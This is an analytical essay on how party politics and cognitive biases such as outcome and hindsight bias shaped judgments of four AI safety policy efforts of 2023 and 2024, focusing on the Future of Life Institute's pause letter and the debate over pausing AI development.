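# How Party Politics Shaped the Verdicts on AI Safety's Policy Efforts of 2023 and 2024

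## The four policy efforts and the political turns that followed

In 2023 and 2024, people who feared that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe made four prominent attempts to influence policy. They published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, and two months later a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction. They also campaigned for SB 1047, a California safety bill, and worked with President Joe Biden's administration. All four efforts began before Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024. Most of the verdicts came afterwards, from critics and defenders who knew which party had won.

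### Who the advocates are

AI safety advocates are people and groups who seek policies to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They often disagree. Some want governments to halt work on the most capable models, while others fund technical research inside the companies that build them.

A few rich donors have supplied much of the money. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of the field, traced more than $1 billion to a small circle: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, later convicted of fraud. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes her research, which attributes by far the largest share to Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy. The total covers research as well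 as advocacy, so it overstates what the donors spent on policy.

These donors are also why critics keep mentioning effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by using evidence and calculation. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded it, and some of its members concluded that preventing threats to humanity's whole future, including rogue AI, should take priority over more immediate causes. Critics often use the movement's name for the entire field of AI safety. Since FTX collapsed in 2022, people have also associated the name with the company's fraud.

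In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made the broadest version of the charge, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that effective altruist billionaires had paid for. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement, told Roytburg that the reality was more fragmented. Adelstein said that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about, and that a risk does not become less real because wealthy people believe in it. Weiss-Blatt's figures support a narrower claim, that many of these groups depend on the same few donors, but they do not establish that the donors directed the four efforts. The signatories of the letter and the statement also included people who did not need the donors' money, such as Elon Musk and the heads of three leading AI companies.

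Large donations from companies to election campaigns over AI came later. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes federal attempts to freeze state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards. Leading the Future, a political fund on the other side, had raised more than $75 million by June 2026, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

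### The four efforts

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the pause letter in March 2023. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and called for six months without training any model larger than GPT-4. More than 1,100 people, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed by 29 March, according to Fortune (2023), but no leading laboratory paused.

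The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May 2023. Its single sentence ranked the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The organisers wanted to open up discussion and publicise how many experts took the danger seriously, and they proposed no law.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a California board to oversee them. The legislature passed it in August 2024 (GZERO Media, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out models by cost and size instead of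 by the danger of their use. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had campaigned for the bill, jointly announced the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

The work with the Biden administration was insider work, done through officials, staff posts and private advice rather than public campaigning. It has no single date or author. The best-known policy of those years is Executive Order 14110 on AI, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including how they protected it from theft and how it performed in safety tests.

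### The political turns

Four later events supply the background against which people judged these efforts.

- **5 November 2024.** Trump won the presidency, and Republicans took the Senate and held the House of Representatives, as Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, recalls.
- **20 January 2025.** On his first day in office Trump revoked Biden's AI order.
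- **1 July 2025.** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and budget bill.
- **3 November 2026.** Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and Trump vowed to veto their bills, according to MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026).

Two of these events are weaker evidence about AI safety than they look. The revocation is one line in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), in a list of 78 actions that Trump cancelled together. Nearby entries concern racial equity, climate, Covid-19 and the order of succession at government departments. In the opening paragraph, Trump complained of diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI. A reader cannot tell from that order alone whether he objected to the safety provisions or simply to Biden,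 who had issued them. Trump gave a reason later, when he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in an order of December 2025.

The Senate vote crossed party lines, but it isn't evidence that senators were worried about extinction. A Democrat, Maria Cantwell, and a Republican, Marsha Blackburn, sponsored the amendment together, and nearly every Republican senator voted against the moratorium, which Trump's technology advisers had backed. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the result as a loss for those advisers and for Silicon Valley. The senators were defending state law in general, and Cantwell's examples in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* were robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles.

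### Who holds power over AI

Congress, the president and the states can all make AI policy in the United States. How long a policy lasts depends largely on who made it and in what form.

Congress can make the most durable rules, because a statute stays in force under later presidents until Congress changes it. It is also the hardest of the three to move. A bill must pass both houses, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a procedure that lets a minority block them. If the president vetoes a bill, two thirds of each house must vote to override. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no statute setting general safety rules for frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Lawmakers usually define these models by the computing power or money used to train them.

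The midterms did not remove these hurdles. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 or more of 435 House seats and 56 Senate seats, short of both thresholds. The party does gain control of committees, hearings and subpoenas in January 2027. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore predicts oversight first and laws later, if at all.

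Presidents can act faster by issuing executive orders, which are written directives, usually to federal officials and agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, an order has the force of law only if it draws on a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. Biden based the reporting duty for AI companies on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so he could impose obligations on private firms as well as on his own officials.

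A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order without a vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), which appeared while Biden's AI order was still in force, traces one series of reversals through four presidencies. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. Other kinds of executive policy are harder to undo. An agency that wants to withdraw a formal rule must normally go through a new rulemaking, while a president can revoke an order quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* quotes the same research service on how much the form of a policy affects how easily it can be undone.

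Trump's orders have the same weakness. In June 2026 he signed one that gives the government limited access to frontier models before release but prohibits any licence or advance approval, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). His successor will be free to tighten or scrap it.

States, meanwhile, have done most of the legislating. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, counted more than 149 important AI laws that at least 40 states had enacted since 2019, under both Republican and Democratic governments. A state law stands unless it conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law. Federal preemption stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, distinguish two main forms. In express preemption, Congress says in the statute that it displaces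 state law. In implied preemption, courts infer this because federal regulation leaves no room for state rules, because nobody could obey both laws, or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for companies that sell nationwide. Opponents want states to be free to experiment and to answer to their own voters. How much freedom states keep depends on whether Congress sets a floor, which lets them add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, chose a floor in November 2026 when she revised the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on the subject, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

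After failing to get preemption from Congress, Trump tried to get some of its effect through an executive order dated 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold certain broadband grants from the states on the list. Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that none of this preempts state law, since a president generally cannot do that alone. He doubted that the lawsuits would overturn the main state laws on frontier safety. He expected the threat to withhold grants, an estimated $21 billion or more, to have more effect, and thought Republican-led states would have more reason to yield than rich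 Democratic ones.

Colorado retreated in May 2026, when its governor signed a weaker replacement for the state's AI law before any court had ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI had brought. The timing alone does not prove that the suits caused the retreat. Not all state Republicans have sided with the White House. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, argued against broad preemption at a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He would leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and give the federal government the catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

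### Three questions that reviews run together

Someone who says "the work with Biden was a mistake" can mean that the effort failed to achieve its aim, that it did damage, or that the people who chose it should have known better. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

To judge whether an effort succeeded, a reviewer has to name its aim and a date. If advocates wanted the government to require reports on the largest models, they had succeeded by the end of October 2023, but if they wanted that requirement to outlast Biden's presidency, they had failed less than fifteen months later. The pause letter is ambiguous in the same way, because it was meant to bring about both a six-month halt and the political will to regulate AI, and only the halt is easy to check.

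Harm is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened if the advocates had chosen differently. A failed effort may change nothing. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but California had no such law before the campaign either, so a critic who sees harm must point to some other effect, such as opponents who organised because of the bill. The most common charge of this kind concerns partisan coding, the process by which a position comes to be seen as belonging to one political party. Anyone who says that advocates turned Republicans against AI safety by working with Biden is also claiming that Republicans would have been friendlier without that work, and needs to support that claim.

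Whether a choice was reasonable depends on the information, alternatives and odds at the time. In 2023 anyone in Washington could have known that the next president might cancel an executive order. Nobody could have known who that president would be, and the main alternative, a statute, would have had to pass a Congress in which each party controlled one chamber. It is still fair to ask whether the advocates took the risk of reversal seriously and did enough to win Republican allies in case it happened. The election result does not answer either question. A later election may change the answers about aims and harm, since policies can be restored and relationships repaired. It should change the answer about reasonableness only if it reveals something new about what the advocates knew when they chose.

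## How results and party loyalty affect judgments of past decisions

In experiments, learning how a decision turned out often changes people's judgment of whether it was a good one, and party labels change whom they blame for a failure. None of these experiments studied AI policy. Psychologists mostly asked students and online volunteers about surgery, bets and obscure wars, and political scientists asked citizens about hurricanes, inflation and pandemics. The findings are a reason to check the verdicts on the advocates' choices, but they can't show that any particular critic or defender misjudged them.

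### Outcome bias

Outcome bias means giving a decision's result more weight than it deserves as evidence of the decision's quality. To isolate this bias, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told people everything the decision-maker knew and then told them the result. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

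Twenty students rated 15 medical cases on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite choice inexcusable) to -3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their average rating of the physician's decision was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of the pairs, rated the success higher in 44%, and rated the failure higher in 9%.

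A student might still have suspected that the physician knew more than the description said. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment in which a fair roulette wheel settled every bet, so nobody could have had extra information. A man chooses an 80% chance of winning $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from 30 to -30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and -6.5 if he lost. If he took the safe $200 instead, they rated his choice 15.1 when the bet would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won, so the result of the rejected option affected the ratings too. Everyone in the experiment knew what the other option would have paid, but critics of a political choice have to guess how the alternative would have turned out.

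In Baron and Hershey's last experiment, people rewarded the worse reasoning. The study asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, and that each would get $20 for a red card. The classmate could draw from an ordinary deck, half of it red, or a mystery deck of unknown mix. In one version, the classmate tried the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a loss, which suggests that the mystery deck has fewer red cards, but less sense after a win. When the classmate won both before and after switching, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let that person choose for them and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

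Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) replicated the basic finding in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, which repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants. They preregistered their main hypotheses and analyses. Each participant saw only one result, so nobody could compare the two versions. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure, which is a large effect, though it comes from a single medical story. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce a related finding that luck also changes people's judgments of how ethical a decision was.

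Participants in the two bypass studies differed on whether results should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and seven said no but showed the bias anyway. Only 44 of Aiyer and colleagues' participants said results should not count, and they too rated successes higher. Most of the others thought it fair to consider the result. Someone who says "it failed, so it was a bad call" may therefore be applying a standard that they would defend and that deserves a response.

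### When a result is evidence about the decision

Baron and Hershey (1988) accept that results can be informative, and they describe two situations in which a result helps to evaluate a decision. In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) examine when judging decisions by their results is justified.

Results can be useful evidence in two situations. The first is when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A family that cannot see the medical file may reasonably take a death during surgery as a sign that the surgeon ignored a warning, especially if the surgeon has a motive to hide it. The second is when the decision is one of a series of similar ones. A player who draws cards from an unknown deck learns something about the next draw, but a player who draws from an ordinary deck and replaces the card each time learns nothing, because they already know the odds.

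The four policy efforts differ in how much of their reasoning a reviewer can see. Anyone can read the pause letter and the extinction-risk statement and assess their reasoning directly. Much of the work with the Biden administration took place in private, so a reviewer who doesn't know what advocates and officials told one another has more reason to treat the result as evidence. A failure is strong evidence of a bad decision only if it was much more likely after a bad decision than after a good one. A presidential election that turned on other issues could undo careful and careless work alike, so a failure caused by such an election is weak evidence that the work was careless. Reviewers can rarely rely on a pattern of results either, because advocates have run few campaigns similar enough to count as repeated trials.

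Baron and Hershey also separate the quality of a decision from responsibility for its consequences. It can make sense to punish people more for worse results, because outsiders often can't find out what those people knew and because a simple rule sets a clear precedent. By the same logic, a donor could stop funding a team that keeps losing without claiming that the team reasoned badly.

### Hindsight bias

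Outcome bias can appear even when everyone agrees on how likely a result was. Hindsight bias makes people who know the result believe it was more predictable than it was. The two can combine, as when a critic who thinks the 2024 election result was obvious in 2023 will also think that advocates who relied on an executive order were careless.

The classic demonstration of hindsight bias is Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the chances of four possible endings. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that said which ending had happened, though for three of these groups the sentence was false. Students who had read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34%,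 while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, the group told that an ending had happened rated it more likely than the group told nothing, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The extra sentence also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this detail 5.8 on a seven-point scale of relevance, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. A reviewer who searches old memos for missed warnings has the same problem, because knowing the result affects which memos look like warnings.

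Asking people to set the result aside barely helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, they still rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know it. When he asked them to guess the estimates of other students who hadn't seen the ending, the gap was 8.7 points. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), hindsight bias arises when people don't realise how much seeing an event has changed their view of the world.

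People misremember their own forecasts too. Before Nixon travelled to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Up to six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Someone who now recalls expecting a Republican backlash against AI safety may therefore be sincere but wrong, so a dated memo or forecast from the time is much better evidence.

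Direct replications of Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students tried to ignore the ending, have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) reproduced the effect with 890 people and found a medium-sized gap of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and a gap of only 0.12 standard deviations when all the comparisons were pooled. FORRT's replication record, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists another failed replication from 2024, but its topic and wording are so close to the Brazilian paper's that the two may not be independent.

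The evidence for hindsight bias extends beyond that one experiment. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers on the subject, including work on labour disputes, medical diagnoses and terrorist attacks. The bias also appears in written accounts. Earlier research had documented it in Wikipedia articles before Meuer (2022) studied it there. This matters for the policy efforts because most people will learn about them from articles written after the results were known.

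Some psychologists doubt that hindsight bias is simply a mistake. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, 2023) found that people who learned the true populations of some countries showed the bias but also made better estimates for other countries. Perhaps people learn from the answer and then can't separate the new knowledge from the old. A strategist who learned a lot from 2024 may therefore plan better for 2028 and still misjudge what others could have known in 2023.

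### Availability

People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called availability. In one experiment in their 1973 paper, they played people recorded lists of names. Some lists contained 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others reversed the sexes. Of the 99 listeners, 80 wrongly said that the sex with the famous names was more numerous, because those names were easier to remember.

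Fischhoff suggested that availability might contribute to hindsight bias, since someone who knows how a story ended can easily picture the steps that led there but struggles to picture steps that would have led elsewhere. Baron and Hershey tested a similar explanation for outcome bias. A death in surgery might make people pay more attention to the risk of death, so that the arguments against operating look stronger than they did beforehand. They asked people to rate both the decision and the importance of each argument. Bad results shifted the importance ratings when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when the patient had chosen it or when the decision concerned a test. Attention therefore explains at most part of outcome bias.

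A governor's veto is easy to remember because it has a date, a signed message and headlines, while an official who quietly drops a bad clause after a phone call leaves almost nothing to remember. If reviewers estimate from memory how often public campaigns backfire and how often private advice works, they are using an unrepresentative sample even before political preferences affect their judgment.

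### Party loyalty and blame

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, when the president was a Republican and both Louisiana's governor and the city's mayor were Democrats. In May 2006, the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo asked a nationally representative sample of 397 American adults which officials they blamed for the deaths and damage. Some people saw the officials' parties or job titles and others did not, according to *Assigning Blame* (2006), a project summary from START, a consortium that studies terrorism. Malhotra and Kuo reported in 2008 that party labels led people to put more blame on officials of the other party, while job titles led them to judge more by who had been responsible for what.

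In a companion article, *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, Malhotra (2008) considered whether information about officials' duties might push the parties further apart, which could happen if party loyalty also shapes people's views on what each level of government should do. Malhotra and Kuo's results are more encouraging, since job titles drew people's attention to officials' duties. If that carries over to AI, a question about "Biden's AI policy" would divide people more than a question about the rule that made companies report their safety tests, even though the rule was part of that policy.

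In an experiment on the attacks of 11 September 2001, *Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution* (Healy, Kuo and Malhotra, 2014) found that party labels again made Democrats and Republicans disagree more about which appointees to blame. *Policy Blame Game* examines rules on masks and businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic, when a mayor and a governor often belonged to different parties. The more people disliked a rule, the more likely they were to blame whichever leader was not from their own party. This tendency was strongest among people who most strongly preferred their own party to the other.

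Unequal blame can have causes other than party loyalty. A voter who already thinks a president is incompetent has some reason to blame the president for bad news and credit someone else for good news. In survey experiments on Covid-19, under Trump and again under Biden, beliefs about the president's competence explained the pattern of blame better than party identity did. A critic who has long thought AI safety advocates inept could blame them for failures for the same reason, without any party loyalty.

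Partisans can also disagree about plain facts. Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, used a national survey from 1988, the last year of Ronald Reagan's presidency, that asked whether inflation had got better or worse since 1980. Inflation had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. More than half of strong Democrats said it had got worse, and fewer than 8% said it had got much better. Among strong Republicans, 13% said it had got worse and 47% said it had got much better. In 2000, after eight years of Bill Clinton, it was Republicans who gave too little credit for a shrinking budget deficit.

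Facts still influenced people's answers. Even most strong Republicans agreed in 2000 that the economy had improved under Clinton, and in 1988 the parties barely differed on whether the deficit had grown. The inflation example is also extreme, since the typical gap between the parties across large sets of factual questions is about 5 to 15 percentage points. Some of that gap probably comes from people cheering for their own side, since later experiments narrowed it by paying people for correct answers.

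Bartels also analyzed a different survey, which interviewed the same people repeatedly between 1990 and 1992 about President George H. W. Bush. Partisan bias was about as large among well-informed people as among the less informed, so knowing a great deal about AI policy may not protect a reviewer from partisan bias. Bartels also points out that it can be rational to interpret ambiguous news in light of existing beliefs. A partisan pattern in the verdicts therefore would not prove that the reviewers were unreasonable.

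### What a review of failures cannot show

Even a reviewer with none of these biases can still go wrong by covering only efforts that failed, an error called selection on the outcome. Baron and Hershey note that this error comes naturally, because governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

The invented figures below show the problem. They describe 100 lobbying campaigns, some of which worked mainly with one party and some with both.

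| Strategy | Failed | Succeeded | Total | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked mainly with one party | 24 | 56 | 80 | 30% |
| Worked with both parties | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40% |
| All campaigns | 32 | 68 | 100 | 32% |

A reviewer who studies only the failures can't tell whether working mainly with one party hurts a campaign, helps it or makes no difference. Of the 32 campaigns that failed, 24, or 75%, worked mainly with one party, which could suggest that the strategy causes failure. But most of the successful campaigns also worked mainly with one party, because most campaigns of any kind did. The one-party campaigns failed less often than the others, at 30% against 40%.

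Even the full table would not show whether working with both parties causes bills to fail. Perhaps lobbyists court both parties only when a bill is already in trouble. The higher failure rate would then reflect the difficulty of the bills, and working with both parties might even have saved some of them. A fair comparison needs campaigns that started with similar odds.

Nobody can fill in a table like this one from only four prominent AI policy efforts, all different in kind. A reviewer can still learn something from a single failure by tracing how it happened. If a legislator who had supported a bill switched sides and gave the sponsors' party ties as the reason, that would be evidence that the ties hurt that bill, but it would not show how often such ties do harm.

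## The pause letter and the goals it was measured against

Within days of publishing the pause letter, its organisers wrote down which of their aims mattered most. Readers can use that record to check what the organisers and their critics said later.

### What the organisers asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the same month as the letter, for at least six months. The organisers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange the pause quickly.

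Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The organisers also wanted developers to help governments build lasting institutions, and listed seven measures, including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. They did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general or to withdraw existing products.

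In its FAQ of 31 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute responded to the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It suggested measuring power by the computation used in training and said a pause could apply above some limit, but it didn't propose a number. Biden's executive order set a threshold for training computation seven months later.

The institute's website shows 31,810 signatures. Bengio and Russell signed, as did Andrew Yang, who had sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, and Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. Engineers from Google and Meta also signed, according to *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023), a web page from ITIF, a technology policy think tank. The early list contained false names because the letter leaked before its release date and pranksters signed other people's names.

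Musk, the best-known signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, before the six months were over. Critics could reasonably suspect that he had wanted his rivals to wait while he caught up. That suspicion doesn't apply to the organisers, who had finished the text before they asked him or the other signatories to sign.

### Three ways to score it

The letter failed in its main request, as its organisers admitted. The Future of Life Institute wrote in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that a pause "never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. Even if laboratories had complied fully, they might not have had to change their plans. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported in *Pause For Thought* (2023) that most people in a debate on the subject expected companies to need more than six months of preparation before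 their next big training run anyway.

The letter looks better as a contribution to public debate. In September 2023, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* judged that the organisers had failed to get a moratorium but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down. It gave four reasons: the letter had made it more normal to voice deep fears about AI, voters were telling pollsters they were worried, the White House had obtained safety commitments from companies, and regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish their rules.

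Most of that list came after the letter, but that doesn't show the letter caused it. ChatGPT was already famous, and GPT-4 would have alarmed some people without any letter. The European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021, and the organisers' FAQ named the Act among the measures they had already supported. UNESCO is a better example of a real, if small, effect, because it cited the letter when urging member states to act faster on its AI ethics principles.

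The third way to judge the letter is by its side effects. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the organisers had lost credibility with AI developers, whose help they needed. He accused them of "virtue signaling" and said, "It hurts the cause." Hoffman was well placed to know what developers thought, but Inflection was one of the companies the organisers wanted to restrain, and he offered no evidence beyond his own impression. Some AI safety experts also later told interviewers that campaigning for a pause had been a mistake.

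Other critics of AI accused the signatories of exaggerating what current models could do. If they did, the letter may even have sped up the AI race by advertising the models. The organisers replied in their FAQ that companies were openly trying to build AI that could match people at almost any task, and that existing systems could already do damage. They cited a 2022 study in which researchers got a drug-discovery model to generate new biochemical weapons. Companies did speed up after March 2023, but the commercial success of ChatGPT is enough to explain that. Anyone who blames the letter would need to find an investor or executive it influenced.

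### What the organisers said they wanted, and when

By September 2023 the letter's organisers and signatories were describing its purpose in several ways. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. In the same statement Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, said he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and see how people responded. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, stressed that the letter had proposed policies as well as giving a warning. He told Axios that the coming British summit on AI safety was the best hope for "slowing down" development, which the reporter described as a subtle reframing of the original goal.

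Six months later, in *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) listed Biden's order, the British summit and the EU's AI Act as progress, but noted that the most powerful systems remained largely ungoverned. He repeated several of the letter's policy proposals but did not renew the request for a six-month halt.

The table sets these aims against the date when the organisers or signatories first stated them.

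| Aim | First stated | Position in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month halt above GPT-4 | Letter, March 2023 | No laboratory had paused |
| Government moratorium if companies did not act | Letter, March 2023 | No government had imposed one |
| Shared safety rules with outside audits | Letter, March 2023 | Aguirre was still asking for them |
| New regulators, liability and other lasting measures | Letter, March 2023 | Some progress in the EU and the US, but little on liability |
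| Political will to regulate | FAQ, 31 March 2023 | Hearings, a summit and new rules, with the letter's share unknown |
| Making experts' fears known | Tallinn, September 2023 | Widespread public concern, with the letter's share unknown |

The FAQ is the best test of whether the organisers later changed their standard for success, because they wrote it before anyone knew the result. In it, they said their "central hope" was for companies to pause and coordinate on how to proceed more safely. They also said the wider measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and that the letter could help channel the political will for them.

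Aguirre's emphasis on policy therefore passes the test. It also weakens a complaint from Gary Marcus, a psychologist who signed the letter. He said in September 2023 that there had been plenty of talk but no new laws. He was right about the laws, but the organisers had never promised any by then.

Tallinn's account is harder to confirm. In the FAQ, the organisers said that the letter had given voice to "a huge undercurrent of concern", but they described this as a reaction they had noticed, not as a goal. Tallinn may still be remembering correctly, since open letters are usually meant to attract attention and he was describing his own motives, not the institute's. But he gave this account after the publicity had succeeded and the pause had failed, and knowing the outcome may have affected his memory.

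The institute called the FAQ a live document that it would keep updating, so some of the wording may date from after 31 March. The FAQ's early signature counts and references to events "in the same week" suggest that most of the text was written by then.

With six aims to choose from, defenders can probably find one that looks fulfilled a year later, and critics one that doesn't, without either side saying anything false. It is fairest to give most weight to the aim that the organisers put first before they knew the result. That aim was the pause, which they didn't get. The letter may have helped bring about the political effects, which were a secondary aim.

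### The arguments about pausing

People worried about AI disagreed at the time about whether the organisers should have wanted a pause. In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate among forecasters and advocates, nearly all of whom thought AI might be extremely dangerous. According to Alexander, nobody argued for the simple six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. He described the letter as a compromise that people signed because they supported one of several stronger or more precise proposals. If he was right, the halt was the main goal for the organisers but not for many signatories.

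On the day the letter made the news, the Center for Data Innovation, which Google, Cisco and eBay helped fund, warned that a pause would let China gain an advantage. The organisers answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody would win by building a system they couldn't control. Their first answer depends on the pause staying short, but they had asked for "at least" six months.

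One problem with a short pause is compute overhang. Chips keep improving while laboratories wait, and when the pause ends, companies can use all the new hardware at once. AI capabilities may then jump suddenly instead of rising in steps. Small steps are safer because researchers can find and fix faults in weaker systems first. The main argument for a pause is that it would give safety researchers and governments more time, but six months is not much time for either.

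Some participants wanted to save the pause until just before AI became dangerous, because researchers learn more about controlling advanced AI when they have advanced models to study. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, argued that theorising before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan replied that some of the early theory had held up. But nobody may recognise the right moment when it comes, which is a reason to pause early.

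**Enforcement.** Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate hearing in April 2023 that a verifiable international agreement to pause would be "close to impossible", Defense Daily reported. He was talking about a deal between countries, whereas the letter's organisers had first asked a handful of companies to pause. But they also wanted every key developer to take part, and a pause that left out foreign laboratories would have faced the objection about China. David Manheim, who favoured regulation, cited treaties that had at least partly worked, such as those limiting nuclear arms and ozone-depleting chemicals. The organisers' own example was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some genetic experiments agreed on rules for resuming them.

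Matthew Barnett feared that a pause would last too long. He noted that the ban on nuclear tests above ground had begun as a temporary measure and become permanent, and argued that an indefinite AI pause would either collapse, releasing all the delayed progress at once, or require ever harsher enforcement. Manheim proposed that governments hold back the most capable models only until they had a regulator able to examine them, rather than until a set date. He doubted that a restriction would survive once everyone agreed it had become irrelevant.

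Manheim concluded that the two sides differed mainly over predictions and hardly at all over values. People who expected AI systems to be safe by default opposed a pause, and people who expected serious trouble were mostly willing to consider one. A reviewer who now calls the letter foolish or wise is often making one of the same predictions.

### The letter in 2025 and 2026

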